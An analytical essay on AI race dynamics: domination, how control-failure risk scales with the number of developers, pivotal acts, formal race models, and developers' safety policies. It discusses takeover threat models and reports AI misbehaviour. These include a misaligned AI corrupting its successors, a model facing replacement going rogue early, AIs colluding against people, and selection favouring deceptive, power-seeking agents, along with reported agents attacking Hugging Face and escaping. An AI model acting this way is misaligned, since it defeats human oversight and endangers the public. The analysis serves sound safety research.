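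An attacker needs a nearly perfect first strike to disarm a nuclear rival. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads and each has an independent 1% chance of surviving. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would have to cut each warhead's chance of survival to about one in 6,000. But the warheads' chances of survival might not be independent, since a superintelligence that found a flaw in the rival's command system could perhaps disable the whole arsenal at once.

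Fearon's argument is convincing if the leader is ahead by a few years' worth of progress, but less so if it is ahead by a century's worth. The argument is almost entirely about domination, since a nuclear arsenal doesn't prevent another country from being first or staying ahead. An arsenal could also deter the leader from bombing a rival's data centres, but probably not from sabotage that the rival couldn't trace. Governments may not believe the argument, which is dangerous because, as Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection, stability depends on what national leaders expect. A state that feared losing its deterrent might attack while it still had one.

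Making weapons also takes time. A superintelligence could design a new missile defence quickly, but people would still have to mine the materials, build the factories and test the result. Chan and colleagues mention experiments, supply chains and regulation as reasons even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much. If the factories took two years to build, a rival three months behind would have most of that time to notice them and respond. Like nuclear deterrence, this delay mainly limits domination. It does little to protect a rival from cyberattacks, which need no new factories. Chan and colleagues use cyberspace as their example of a domain where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

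Even overwhelming power may not produce obedience. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and to the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who have used Stone Age tools to resist outside contact. India could easily take the island if it were willing to kill the inhabitants, so these cases show only that domination is harder when the winner limits the harm it will inflict or suffer. A leader might get around this by buying influence instead of fighting for it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* discusses whether an early lead could compound into lasting economic dominance, even if rivals' AI models became equally capable.

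### When the AI has the advantage

In all these cases, the developer controls its own system. If the developer loses control, the AI has the lead in capability, and some obstacles to domination weaken. A government that wants to spread its values has to limit killing and destruction, but a rogue AI might not care about either. Mateusz notes that an AI could therefore take over or badly destabilise civilisation even if no country could have used it to gain a reliable advantage over another. Nuclear retaliation would be less of a threat to a system with copies in several countries and no population to protect, though it could still destroy the power stations and data centres the system runs on. Slow production would hold back an AI as much as a state, unless the AI could persuade or pay people to build what it needed.

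The same loop that increases the leader's advantage could also help the AI keep that advantage for itself. Ord warns that a single misaligned system doing AI research could deliberately corrupt every later one. It could wait while its developer handed it more of the work, and pass its goals on to more capable successors, without having to escape or attack anyone at first.

*The polarity problem* is about whether the first AI that seeks power would end up with no rival of comparable power. The answer depends largely on how fast it gains power compared with how soon the next such AI appears. If it needed two months to become secure and the next one was three months away, it could prevent the other from ever becoming a threat. If it needed two years, it would probably face several competitors. A developer that extends its lead over rivals also gives its own system more time without a comparable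 AI to oppose it.

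## What the number of developers does to containment

Someone who doubts that any country could use superintelligence to dominate the world might still want one developer to finish far ahead for safety, because fewer developers means fewer chances for a system to escape. A developer with a long lead could also slow down and work on safety without being overtaken. If its system stayed under control, it could use that system to stop others from releasing a dangerous one.

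### How the risk adds up

Suppose that n developers each build a superintelligence, and that each has the same probability q of losing control of it. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses control is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 5% with one developer, 23% with five and 40% with ten. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, counts 12 companies that have adopted formal safety frameworks for their most advanced models. Some of them may never get near superintelligence, but if all 12 did, the chance of at least one failure would be 46%.

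The number of developers also tends to grow. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky predicts that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well, because chips are widely available and researchers keep improving and publishing the methods. Open-weight models are already only months behind the leaders, so the gap may be shorter than two years.

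The assumption that failures are independent is doubtful. AI companies train their models in similar ways, read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they may well make the same mistakes. If one flaw shared by all their methods caused every failure, either every developer would lose control or none would, and the risk would stay at 5% however many developers there were. The middle column of the table assumes a 2.5% chance that a shared flaw causes every developer to lose control, plus enough independent risk to bring each developer's total to 5%.

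| Developers | All failures independent | About half the risk shared | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 5% |

When developers' failures share a cause, the chance that at least one loses control is lower, but the chance that all of them do is far higher. Suppose each of five developers has a one in twenty chance of losing control. If they fail independently, the chance that all five lose control is about one in three million. If one shared cause decides whether they fail, it is one in twenty. Shared causes therefore weaken any plan that relies on well-controlled systems to help deal with a rogue one.

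The number of developers matters most when control is difficult but not hopeless. Yudkowsky thinks current methods would almost certainly fail. If each developer had a 95% chance of losing control, cutting the number of developers from ten to one would reduce the total risk only from nearly 100% to 95%.

A single developer also takes the risk more than once if it keeps building new systems. Ten successive systems from one company, each with an independent 5% chance of escaping, carry the same 40% chance of at least one escape as one system from each of ten companies. But a sole developer could learn from each system before building the next, and it would have no rivals to hurry it. It would need a 23% chance of failure to be as dangerous as five developers at 5% each, so it could be much more careless than any of them and still pose less risk than the five combined.

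### Spending a lead on safety

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner makes the main case for a long lead. He argues that a leader could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or by moving a large share of its computers to alignment research. He thinks a country with a two-year lead could do this and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead would have no margin for safety. He also proposes that the United States offer China and others a deal once its victory is clear. They would accept limits on building superintelligence, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and leave their internal affairs alone.

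More time would probably help, but nobody knows how much. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in a world with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75% in one where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort on safety. These are one researcher's estimates, and the two worlds differ in political will as well as time, so the gap overstates how much extra time alone would reduce the risk.

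The leading developer would get the most from a pause if it waited to pause until AI could do much of the safety research. But it would then be relying on the systems whose goals it was trying to check.

The leading developer would also have to know how long its lead was. Suppose it thinks it is six months ahead and pauses for four. If a secret project is only three months behind, that project will be a month ahead when the pause ends. If a rival has stolen the leader's weights, the leader may have no lead at all.

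Katzke and Futerman (2024) raise a more serious problem in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A nuclear-armed rival that saw the United States pulling ahead would then have a strong reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the superintelligence was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to stay below the threshold for nuclear retaliation.

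Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid that danger. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The rival might not know how close the United States was, but a project this large is hard to hide, because other countries can watch its electricity use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers. Or the rival might still expect to win, but only if the race were so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. They also cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

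On these assumptions, the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants could be more likely to start a war than a two-month lead. He partly concedes this, since he expects the incentives for a first strike to be tremendous, at least initially. The argument is weaker if governments doubt that superintelligence would be decisive, as many may for now. It gets stronger each time a politician or chief executive announces that the winner will dominate the world.

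Even a leading developer that is safe from attack may choose not to use its lead to slow down. Anthropic, the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the explicit promise to pause, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an advocate of such commitments replied that they were meant to lead to regulation, and that earlier writing about them had generally discussed escape clauses.

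Anthropic had close rivals when it made this change, and a company two years ahead would give up much less by stopping. Companies do sometimes stop, as OpenAI did when it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI was responding to a public failure, and Aschenbrenner's plan needs the leading company to stop while everything seems to be going well.

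### Pivotal acts

A careful leading developer would not make the world safe by building one safe system, because less careful developers would still be working on theirs. Yudkowsky concludes that the leader would need to use its system to carry out a "pivotal act", a single large task that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example in *AGI Ruin* is burning all GPUs, the chips most AI runs on. He chose it to show roughly how powerful the leader's AI would have to be, and doesn't recommend doing it.

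Yudkowsky also argues that there is no "weak pivotal act", meaning a way for an AI too weak to be dangerous to stop every other AI project in the world. If such an AI could do this, people could probably do it without the AI, and they can't. In his view, the leading developer would therefore have to run a system capable of killing everyone and rely on its design to prevent that, as nuclear reactor operators rely on design to prevent a meltdown. He would accept an AI that performed the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he doesn't think developers are on course to achieve even that.

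In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre agrees that a developer hasn't won until it has stopped the others, and he considers how it might do so. Military force would mean war, and he expects cyberattacks to escalate into war too. He dismisses as "magical thinking" the idea that an AI could persuade rivals to simply stop, and he is equally scornful of the idea that the developer could get rich enough to buy them all.

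If a pivotal act did work, it could reduce the total risk even if it was quite dangerous. The ten developers with independent 5% risks have a 40% chance of at least one failure. Suppose the leader finishes first and, if it keeps control of its system, can certainly stop the other nine. The only remaining risk is then that the leader loses control. That risk would rise above 5%, because the act requires a more powerful system with more freedom, but if it stayed below 40%, the world would still be safer. If half the risk is shared, the limit falls to 25%. If all of it is shared, the limit is 5% and the act can only make things worse.

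This calculation leaves out the risk of war, and it depends on the leader's estimate of its own chance of losing control. The people making that estimate would have spent years trying to build the system and would be under pressure to use it before someone else caught up.

A single act might not be enough either. If the leader destroyed every AI chip in the world, others could build new chip factories within a few years. To prevent that, the leader would have to inspect factories and data centres for as long as anyone remembered how to make a superintelligence, which amounts to permanently governing a large part of the world economy.

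Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. If other companies learn that a developer intends to disable their computers by hacking, sabotage or threats, they will fear for their safety and race harder. The developer would also have to hire people comfortable treating the rest of the world as an enemy, and Critch expects them to have trouble trusting one another.

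Critch accepts that someone may have to shut down unsafe projects, and thinks humanity should develop tools for destroying AI hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers taking this on themselves. Long before it had a superintelligence, a company could show its most alarming results to influential outsiders, who could help bring in regulation. The sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, recommends many actions by many institutions instead of one drastic act. Coordinating them would take more effort, but no single group would have to take such extreme risks.

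Critch's approach is more likely to be accepted, since a country would sooner admit inspectors than tolerate a foreign company wrecking its data centres, but it may be too slow. Yudkowsky argues that if all the powerful actors held back, they would only delay the danger, because weaker ones could eventually build the same thing unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely. Stopping that progress would take an international agreement far stricter than any yet in force for AI.

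### A winner that can't keep control

All of this assumes that the leading developer can control its own system. Aguirre doesn't think it could, and concludes in *Control Inversion* that being first would "merely determine who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world".

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the race make loss of control both more likely and more harmful, though they don't take a position on how likely it is. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. To gain such an advantage before rivals caught up, the AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, so its developers would have little time to test whether safety methods that had worked on weaker systems still worked on this one.

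Aguirre's conclusion is correct if control is impossible, since it would then make little difference who went first. If control is very difficult but possible, the order could matter a great deal, because a careful developer with time to spare would have better odds than a careless one in a hurry. The case for a pivotal act therefore depends on a fairly narrow range of difficulty. Control has to be hard enough that some followers would fail, but easy enough that the leader succeeds at the first attempt, with a system powerful enough to stop all the others.

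### A winner without a check

If the leader keeps control and stops everyone else, it will have no foreign rival, and nobody at home may be able to overrule it. As Katzke and Futerman point out, whoever commanded the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies, so a coup would be far more likely to succeed. In a shorter AI Frontiers article, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), they cite James Madison's principle that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition" and ask how Congress could oversee an agency with that much power, or how a court could enforce a ruling against it.

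Rulers have always needed the cooperation of people who might refuse. The forum post *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* observes that a human army can mutiny if it loses morale or trust in its leaders, while an army of aligned AIs can't. Aschenbrenner makes the same point about dictators, who could use perfectly obedient robot police to rule without fear of a coup or a popular rebellion. He uses this to argue that democracies should win the race. But a president or chief executive in a democracy with the same robots would be just as safe from mutiny, and the public would have to trust them to give the power back.

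Aschenbrenner hopes that the American constitutional tradition would restrain the winner, but *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that a large enough strategic advantage can make formal checks and balances irrelevant in practice. In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not any system goes rogue. He adds that some alignment work increases the danger by speeding up progress towards superintelligence.

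Developers could try to build a check on its operators into the AI itself. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the AI would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. This would protect the public from the operators but also give the operators less control over the AI. Someone would have to choose the principles, and a race leaves little time for that. The secrecy of a military project would also keep most people out of the decision.

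A government could instead divide the authority, so that the AI would act on major orders only if, say, the president, the legislature and a court all agreed. This would be slow in an emergency, and it would fail if one person came to control all three. But it would be much easier to set up before anyone had a superintelligence than afterwards, when whoever commanded it would have to agree to give up power.

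Other countries might not accept even a benevolent winner of the race. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that an aligned superintelligence would greatly advance whatever values its makers chose, so people and states with other values, possibly including nuclear powers, might take extreme measures to prevent this.

### Balance among several superintelligences

These dangers are the best reason to want several developers instead of one. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann describe decentralised ways to reduce such risks. They open with another remark of Madison's, that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. If several superintelligences were about equally powerful, no single developer could easily impose its will on the rest, and each system might expose flaws in the others' work, warn people of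 a plot or help defend them against an attack.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argues that the world would already have other AI systems with superintelligent abilities by the time anyone built a dangerous superintelligent agent. People could use those systems to defend themselves, so the agent would face much stronger opposition than it would today.

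The 23% risk for five developers is based on treating any loss of control as a catastrophe. If controlled systems can always contain rogue ones that they outnumber, a catastrophe requires at least three of the five developers to fail. The chance of that is about 0.1% if failures are independent, far below the 5% for a single developer. If half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share, the chance is about 2.5%, almost all of it from that flaw. Five developers could therefore be much more dangerous than one or much safer, depending on whether the other systems can stop a single rogue one and on how different the developers' methods are.

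There is some reason to think the others could stop it. A misaligned AI may not be able to wait until it is sure to win, because its developer will soon replace it with a newer model. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that such a system might prefer a small chance of success to certain deletion, and cites Ord's point that a model facing replacement within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance of succeeding. Early attempts would then come from systems not much stronger than their opponents, and people could learn from defeating them.

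#### Collusion

The AIs might cooperate against people. OpenAI's agents cooperated to attack Hugging Face, but they came from one company and were working on the same kind of task, so this is weak evidence of what rival systems with different goals would do. But rival systems could still share an interest in stopping people from switching them off.

The AIs could also reach agreements with each other that harm people. In 1884 and 1885, rival European powers, none of which could dominate the others, met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa. No African state took part. A balance of power protects those who have enough power to be part of it, and people might not have enough if they depended on the AIs for their defence.

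Competition could make the AIs themselves worse. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that the agents best at spreading themselves will tend to be selfish. It also argues that companies and governments will adopt whichever agents are most effective against their rivals, and that these will tend to be deceptive and seek power. Buyers could reward honesty instead if they could measure it, but a company that is losing customers may well choose the agent that wins them back, even if that agent is less honest.

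#### War, and the advantage of the attacker

Aguirre thinks that if several hostile governments or companies each kept control of a superintelligence, the result would look like war. People could suffer badly even if nobody won. Two AIs fighting over an electricity grid might each cut off the parts the other was using and leave a city without power, even though neither was trying to harm its inhabitants.

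A balance also requires that defence be possible. Some attacks are much easier to make than to stop. An engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks, while a vaccine would take longer to manufacture and give to billions of people, even if an AI designed it in an afternoon. Defenders might do better in other areas. They would start with most of the world's data centres, and they could use AI to find and fix security holes before anyone attacked. A system trying to take over the world would look for the area where defence was weakest.

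Defenders also have to follow rules that attackers can ignore. An AI that obeys its operators must stay within the law, because its operators are liable for what it does. It might have no right to break into a stranger's computer to delete a rogue AI hiding there. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* presents this as a problem for LeCun's hope that good AI will stop bad AI. Governments could pass emergency laws allowing such break-ins, as they do for firefighters entering a burning house, but they would have to decide in advance which AIs to trust with that power.

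Aguirre thinks good AI might help contain bad AI, but only if people gave the good AI huge authority. A defensive system that has to respond in seconds can't wait for people to approve each move. The AIs might then spend years preventing one another from taking over, while people had less and less say in what any of them did.

*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes avoiding this by having states, rather than superintelligences, balance one another. States and an international body would monitor the supply of AI chips and prevent anyone from building systems above an agreed level of capability outside the monitored scheme. If the body became tyrannical, states could respond with measures ranging from collective off-switches to, in extreme cases, intervention by a single state. This could preserve a balance without relying on AIs to maintain it, but only if the states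 reached an agreement before the race ended.

### Four cases

The table shows the likely result with one developer and with several, depending on whether control is solved. "Solved" means that every developer has working methods of control and uses them. If only some developers have such methods, the result is closer to the last row, since one careless developer can release a rogue system. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes the kind of gradual loss of influence shown in the third row, which can happen without any AI seizing power.

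| Developers | Control | Likely result | What would most improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Solved | Whoever commands the AI can stop other projects and may rule without a check | Dividing authority over the AI before it exists |
| One | Not solved | The AI gains the advantage, with no comparable system to oppose it | Delaying the system until control is solved |
| Several | Solved | No AI escapes, but rival owners may go to war, and people may gradually lose influence | Agreements between the owners, and laws that keep people in important roles |
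| Several | Not solved | At least one AI probably escapes, and people's safety depends on whether other systems can and will stop it | Developers using different methods, and stronger defences outside the AI companies |

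## How racing changes the care developers take

The calculations for one, five or ten developers used a fixed chance of losing control for each developer. In a race that chance could rise, because a developer that spends time on safety may lose to one that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure, which later researchers have extended.

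### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

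Each team's payoff is:

- 1 if it wins and its AI works safely
- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works safely
- 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, whoever built it

The number e is the winner's advantage, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team with e = 0.3 would rather win with a 29% risk of disaster than have a rival win safely. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials in a real race would reason this way and take a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

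The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 4, that point is only a quarter of the highest possible capability. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can drop its precautions and overtake a rival that takes full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

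#### Nobody knows any team's capability

This was roughly the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because it might have won anyway and would now be more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

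s = μ/(en),

and the teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

Suppose there are five teams, with μ = 4 and e = 1. The formula gives s = 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by 0.0025, which is worth 0.0025 × 0.8 = 0.002. It would also lose 0.01 × 1/5 = 0.002, so it has no reason to change.

#### Each team knows its own capability

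A team with capability x now chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. In the example this is x/5, so a team with capability 3 chooses 0.6 and a very weak team takes almost no precautions. The most capable team still wins. As long as μ is below en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is

1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)],

which comes to 33% in the example.

#### Everyone knows every team's capability

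Only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, now matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. Winning at that level would be worth s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that, or complete safety if its margin is large enough. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. When μ is at least e, the average risk over all possible margins is

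1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ],

or 45% in the example.

### What raises the risk in the model

The table applies the formulas to the example and to four variations.

| Teams | Winner's advantage (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
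| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The model is useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, but its percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure e or μ for a real race. The zeros come from the assumption that a team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to wait, and nobody knows how to do that for a superintelligence.

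The risk falls as capability becomes more important, because teams then gain little by cutting precautions. It also falls as the winner's advantage shrinks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce this advantage by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. They think people have less influence over the importance of capability, which depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour research in which taking risks adds little speed.

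More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, at μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that fits the usual pattern, in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

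Surprisingly, a race is more dangerous when teams know each other's strength. Teams that know only their own strength take large risks when they are weak, so a reckless team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When teams can see each other's strength, two excellent teams will both cut their precautions if they are nearly tied, and a near tie at the top is much more likely than every team being weak. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that people would be better off not knowing something.

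Their result does not hold everywhere in the model. In the last row of the table, where the winner's advantage and the importance of capability are both low, the race is safer when each team knows every team's capability than when it knows only its own. They also warn that secrecy can destroy the trust teams need to reach agreements.

### When luck matters too

The best score always wins in this model, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that assumption. Two states compete, and if k is a state's capability minus its safety level, the first state wins with probability

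exp(mk₁)/[exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The number m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 1, a state with a score 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time. If m is 6, it wins 65% of the time, and if m is 50, it wins 99% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find they are far apart and compete less hard, or find they are close and cut their precautions drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races with a large winner's advantage. In the case they plot, openness becomes more dangerous once m passes about 6. Below that, states are safer if they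 know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Knowing neither is still at least as safe as knowing only their own, as in the earlier model.

The missile race of the 1950s is good evidence that a country can race against a rival that only appears to be ahead. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, perhaps hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force privately believed them, and the country hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4 and had discovered its mistake. However, this example concerns the number of missiles more than the care engineers took with them.

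The race to build the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent far more to build one quickly. The AI race could also become more decisive if small leads compound because AI speeds up AI research. Knowledge of a close rival would then become more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that exaggerating how fast and certain progress is may make developers less careful for no good reason.

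They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This matters for AI because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any developer had won the race. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care. With e = 1 and no information about capabilities, both states then choose half the safety level they would otherwise choose, provided that level was below the maximum. A state also becomes less careful when its rival is less concerned about a disaster.

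### What the models leave out

In both models, every precaution slows a team down. But customers want an AI that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so some safety work also makes a better product. A contributor to the forum discussion *AI arms race* made this point about the original model. In the example with five teams that know nothing about capability, if safety work restores a fifth of the speed it takes away, the equilibrium becomes μ/(0.8en) = 1 and the risk of disaster falls from 20% to zero. However, customers reward only the safety they notice, and they can't see whether a model would behave differently once it was able to escape.

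Liability could also make developers more careful. In the same example, a penalty equal to a quarter of the value of winning, paid by whichever team causes a disaster, would be enough to make complete safety the best choice. If μ were 1 instead of 4, the penalty would have to be four times the value of winning. Courts could not collect a penalty after a superintelligence had taken over, so liability works best against the smaller accidents that might come first, such as a data breach or a damaged power grid.

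A real race also has many rounds. *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) model teams that choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. In the later model, teams earn money from intermediate products in proportion to their speed, so an unsafe team that moves twice as fast as its safe rival takes two-thirds of the market even before it wins the race. But a disaster costs the unsafe team everything it has earned. Because the danger in these models falls mainly on the team that takes the risk, they fit a company that ruins itself better than one that endangers everybody.

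When a race has repeated rounds, developers can respond to one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play such a race. Participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had chosen it. Those who were ahead tended to become more careful, while those who fell behind kept taking risks. This matches the equilibrium in which weak teams take the fewest precautions, and it suggests that even people who don't especially like risk can drift into a careless race. However, the participants risked only a setback to themselves in a game, while a company's board has more time to think and much more to lose.

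If rivals are to stay careful over many rounds, each has to be able to see whether the others are doing the same. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms decide how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep a moderate pace. Although ignorance of a rival's capabilities can protect people in a single contest between close rivals, it can prevent cooperation in a long relationship. Developers could learn more by testing each other's systems, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that two of the leading rivals had come close to agreeing to do so.

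Both original models also assume that each team knows exactly how risky its choice is. Rendall and colleagues point out that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. This makes a race more dangerous than the formulas imply. If five equally responsible companies each estimate the danger and go as fast as they think is safe, the one with the lowest estimate will be in front, and its estimate may be the least accurate.

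Finally, the models include only one disaster, with no smaller accidents before it to serve as warnings. In practice, a frightening accident that falls short of disaster may lead a developer to take more care. Judging how much this happens during a race requires looking at the record of the past two years.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic is the clearest documented case of competition weakening a safety policy. When it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it explained that a pause by one company could make the world less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that making commitments alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

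This is the same reasoning as in the 2013 model, in which a team that insists on complete safety may lose the race to a less careful one. Each developer can make this argument about the others, so all of them can end up less careful than any of them wanted. Anthropic itself gave competition as the reason for the change, but the change concerns a promise and is not evidence that the company took less care over any particular model. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, provides for published risk reports and external review, and has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

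OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an explicit competitor clause. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and three conditions apply:

- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
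- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than a general freedom to respond to rivals, because fear of falling behind isn't enough to meet them. Their weak point is the comparison with the other developer. If every company had the same clause, one careless release would allow all the others to lower their safeguards to just above that developer's level. Each could also argue that its release added little risk because the dangerous capability was already available. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards but doesn't show that the company has done so. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework.

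### Decisions under pressure

Months before OpenAI's agents escaped, two employees warned top executives about security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), an article by New York Times reporters. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the company could release its models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

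If the account is right, the company put a release date ahead of a specific security concern, which is the kind of choice the race models describe. The role of rivals is still an inference, since a company may also hurry because of investors, customers or its own plans.

The reorganisation of OpenAI's Preparedness team is weaker evidence. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, and the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and quotes the company's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

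Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate risks, but they disagree about whether this amounts to disbanding the team. Constantin argues that no single team now considers all the risks together. That would be a loss, but specialists may also work better alongside the people who build the models. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public. The public account doesn't show that pressure from rivals caused the change or that the assessments became less careful.

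### Delays and pauses

There is also evidence of greater care. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its nearly finished Astra model. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that no leading company had publicly slowed a model for this reason before.

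OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Many other research tasks were still waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. This is a measurable form of the burden in the 2013 model, and OpenAI accepted it while its rivals kept working.

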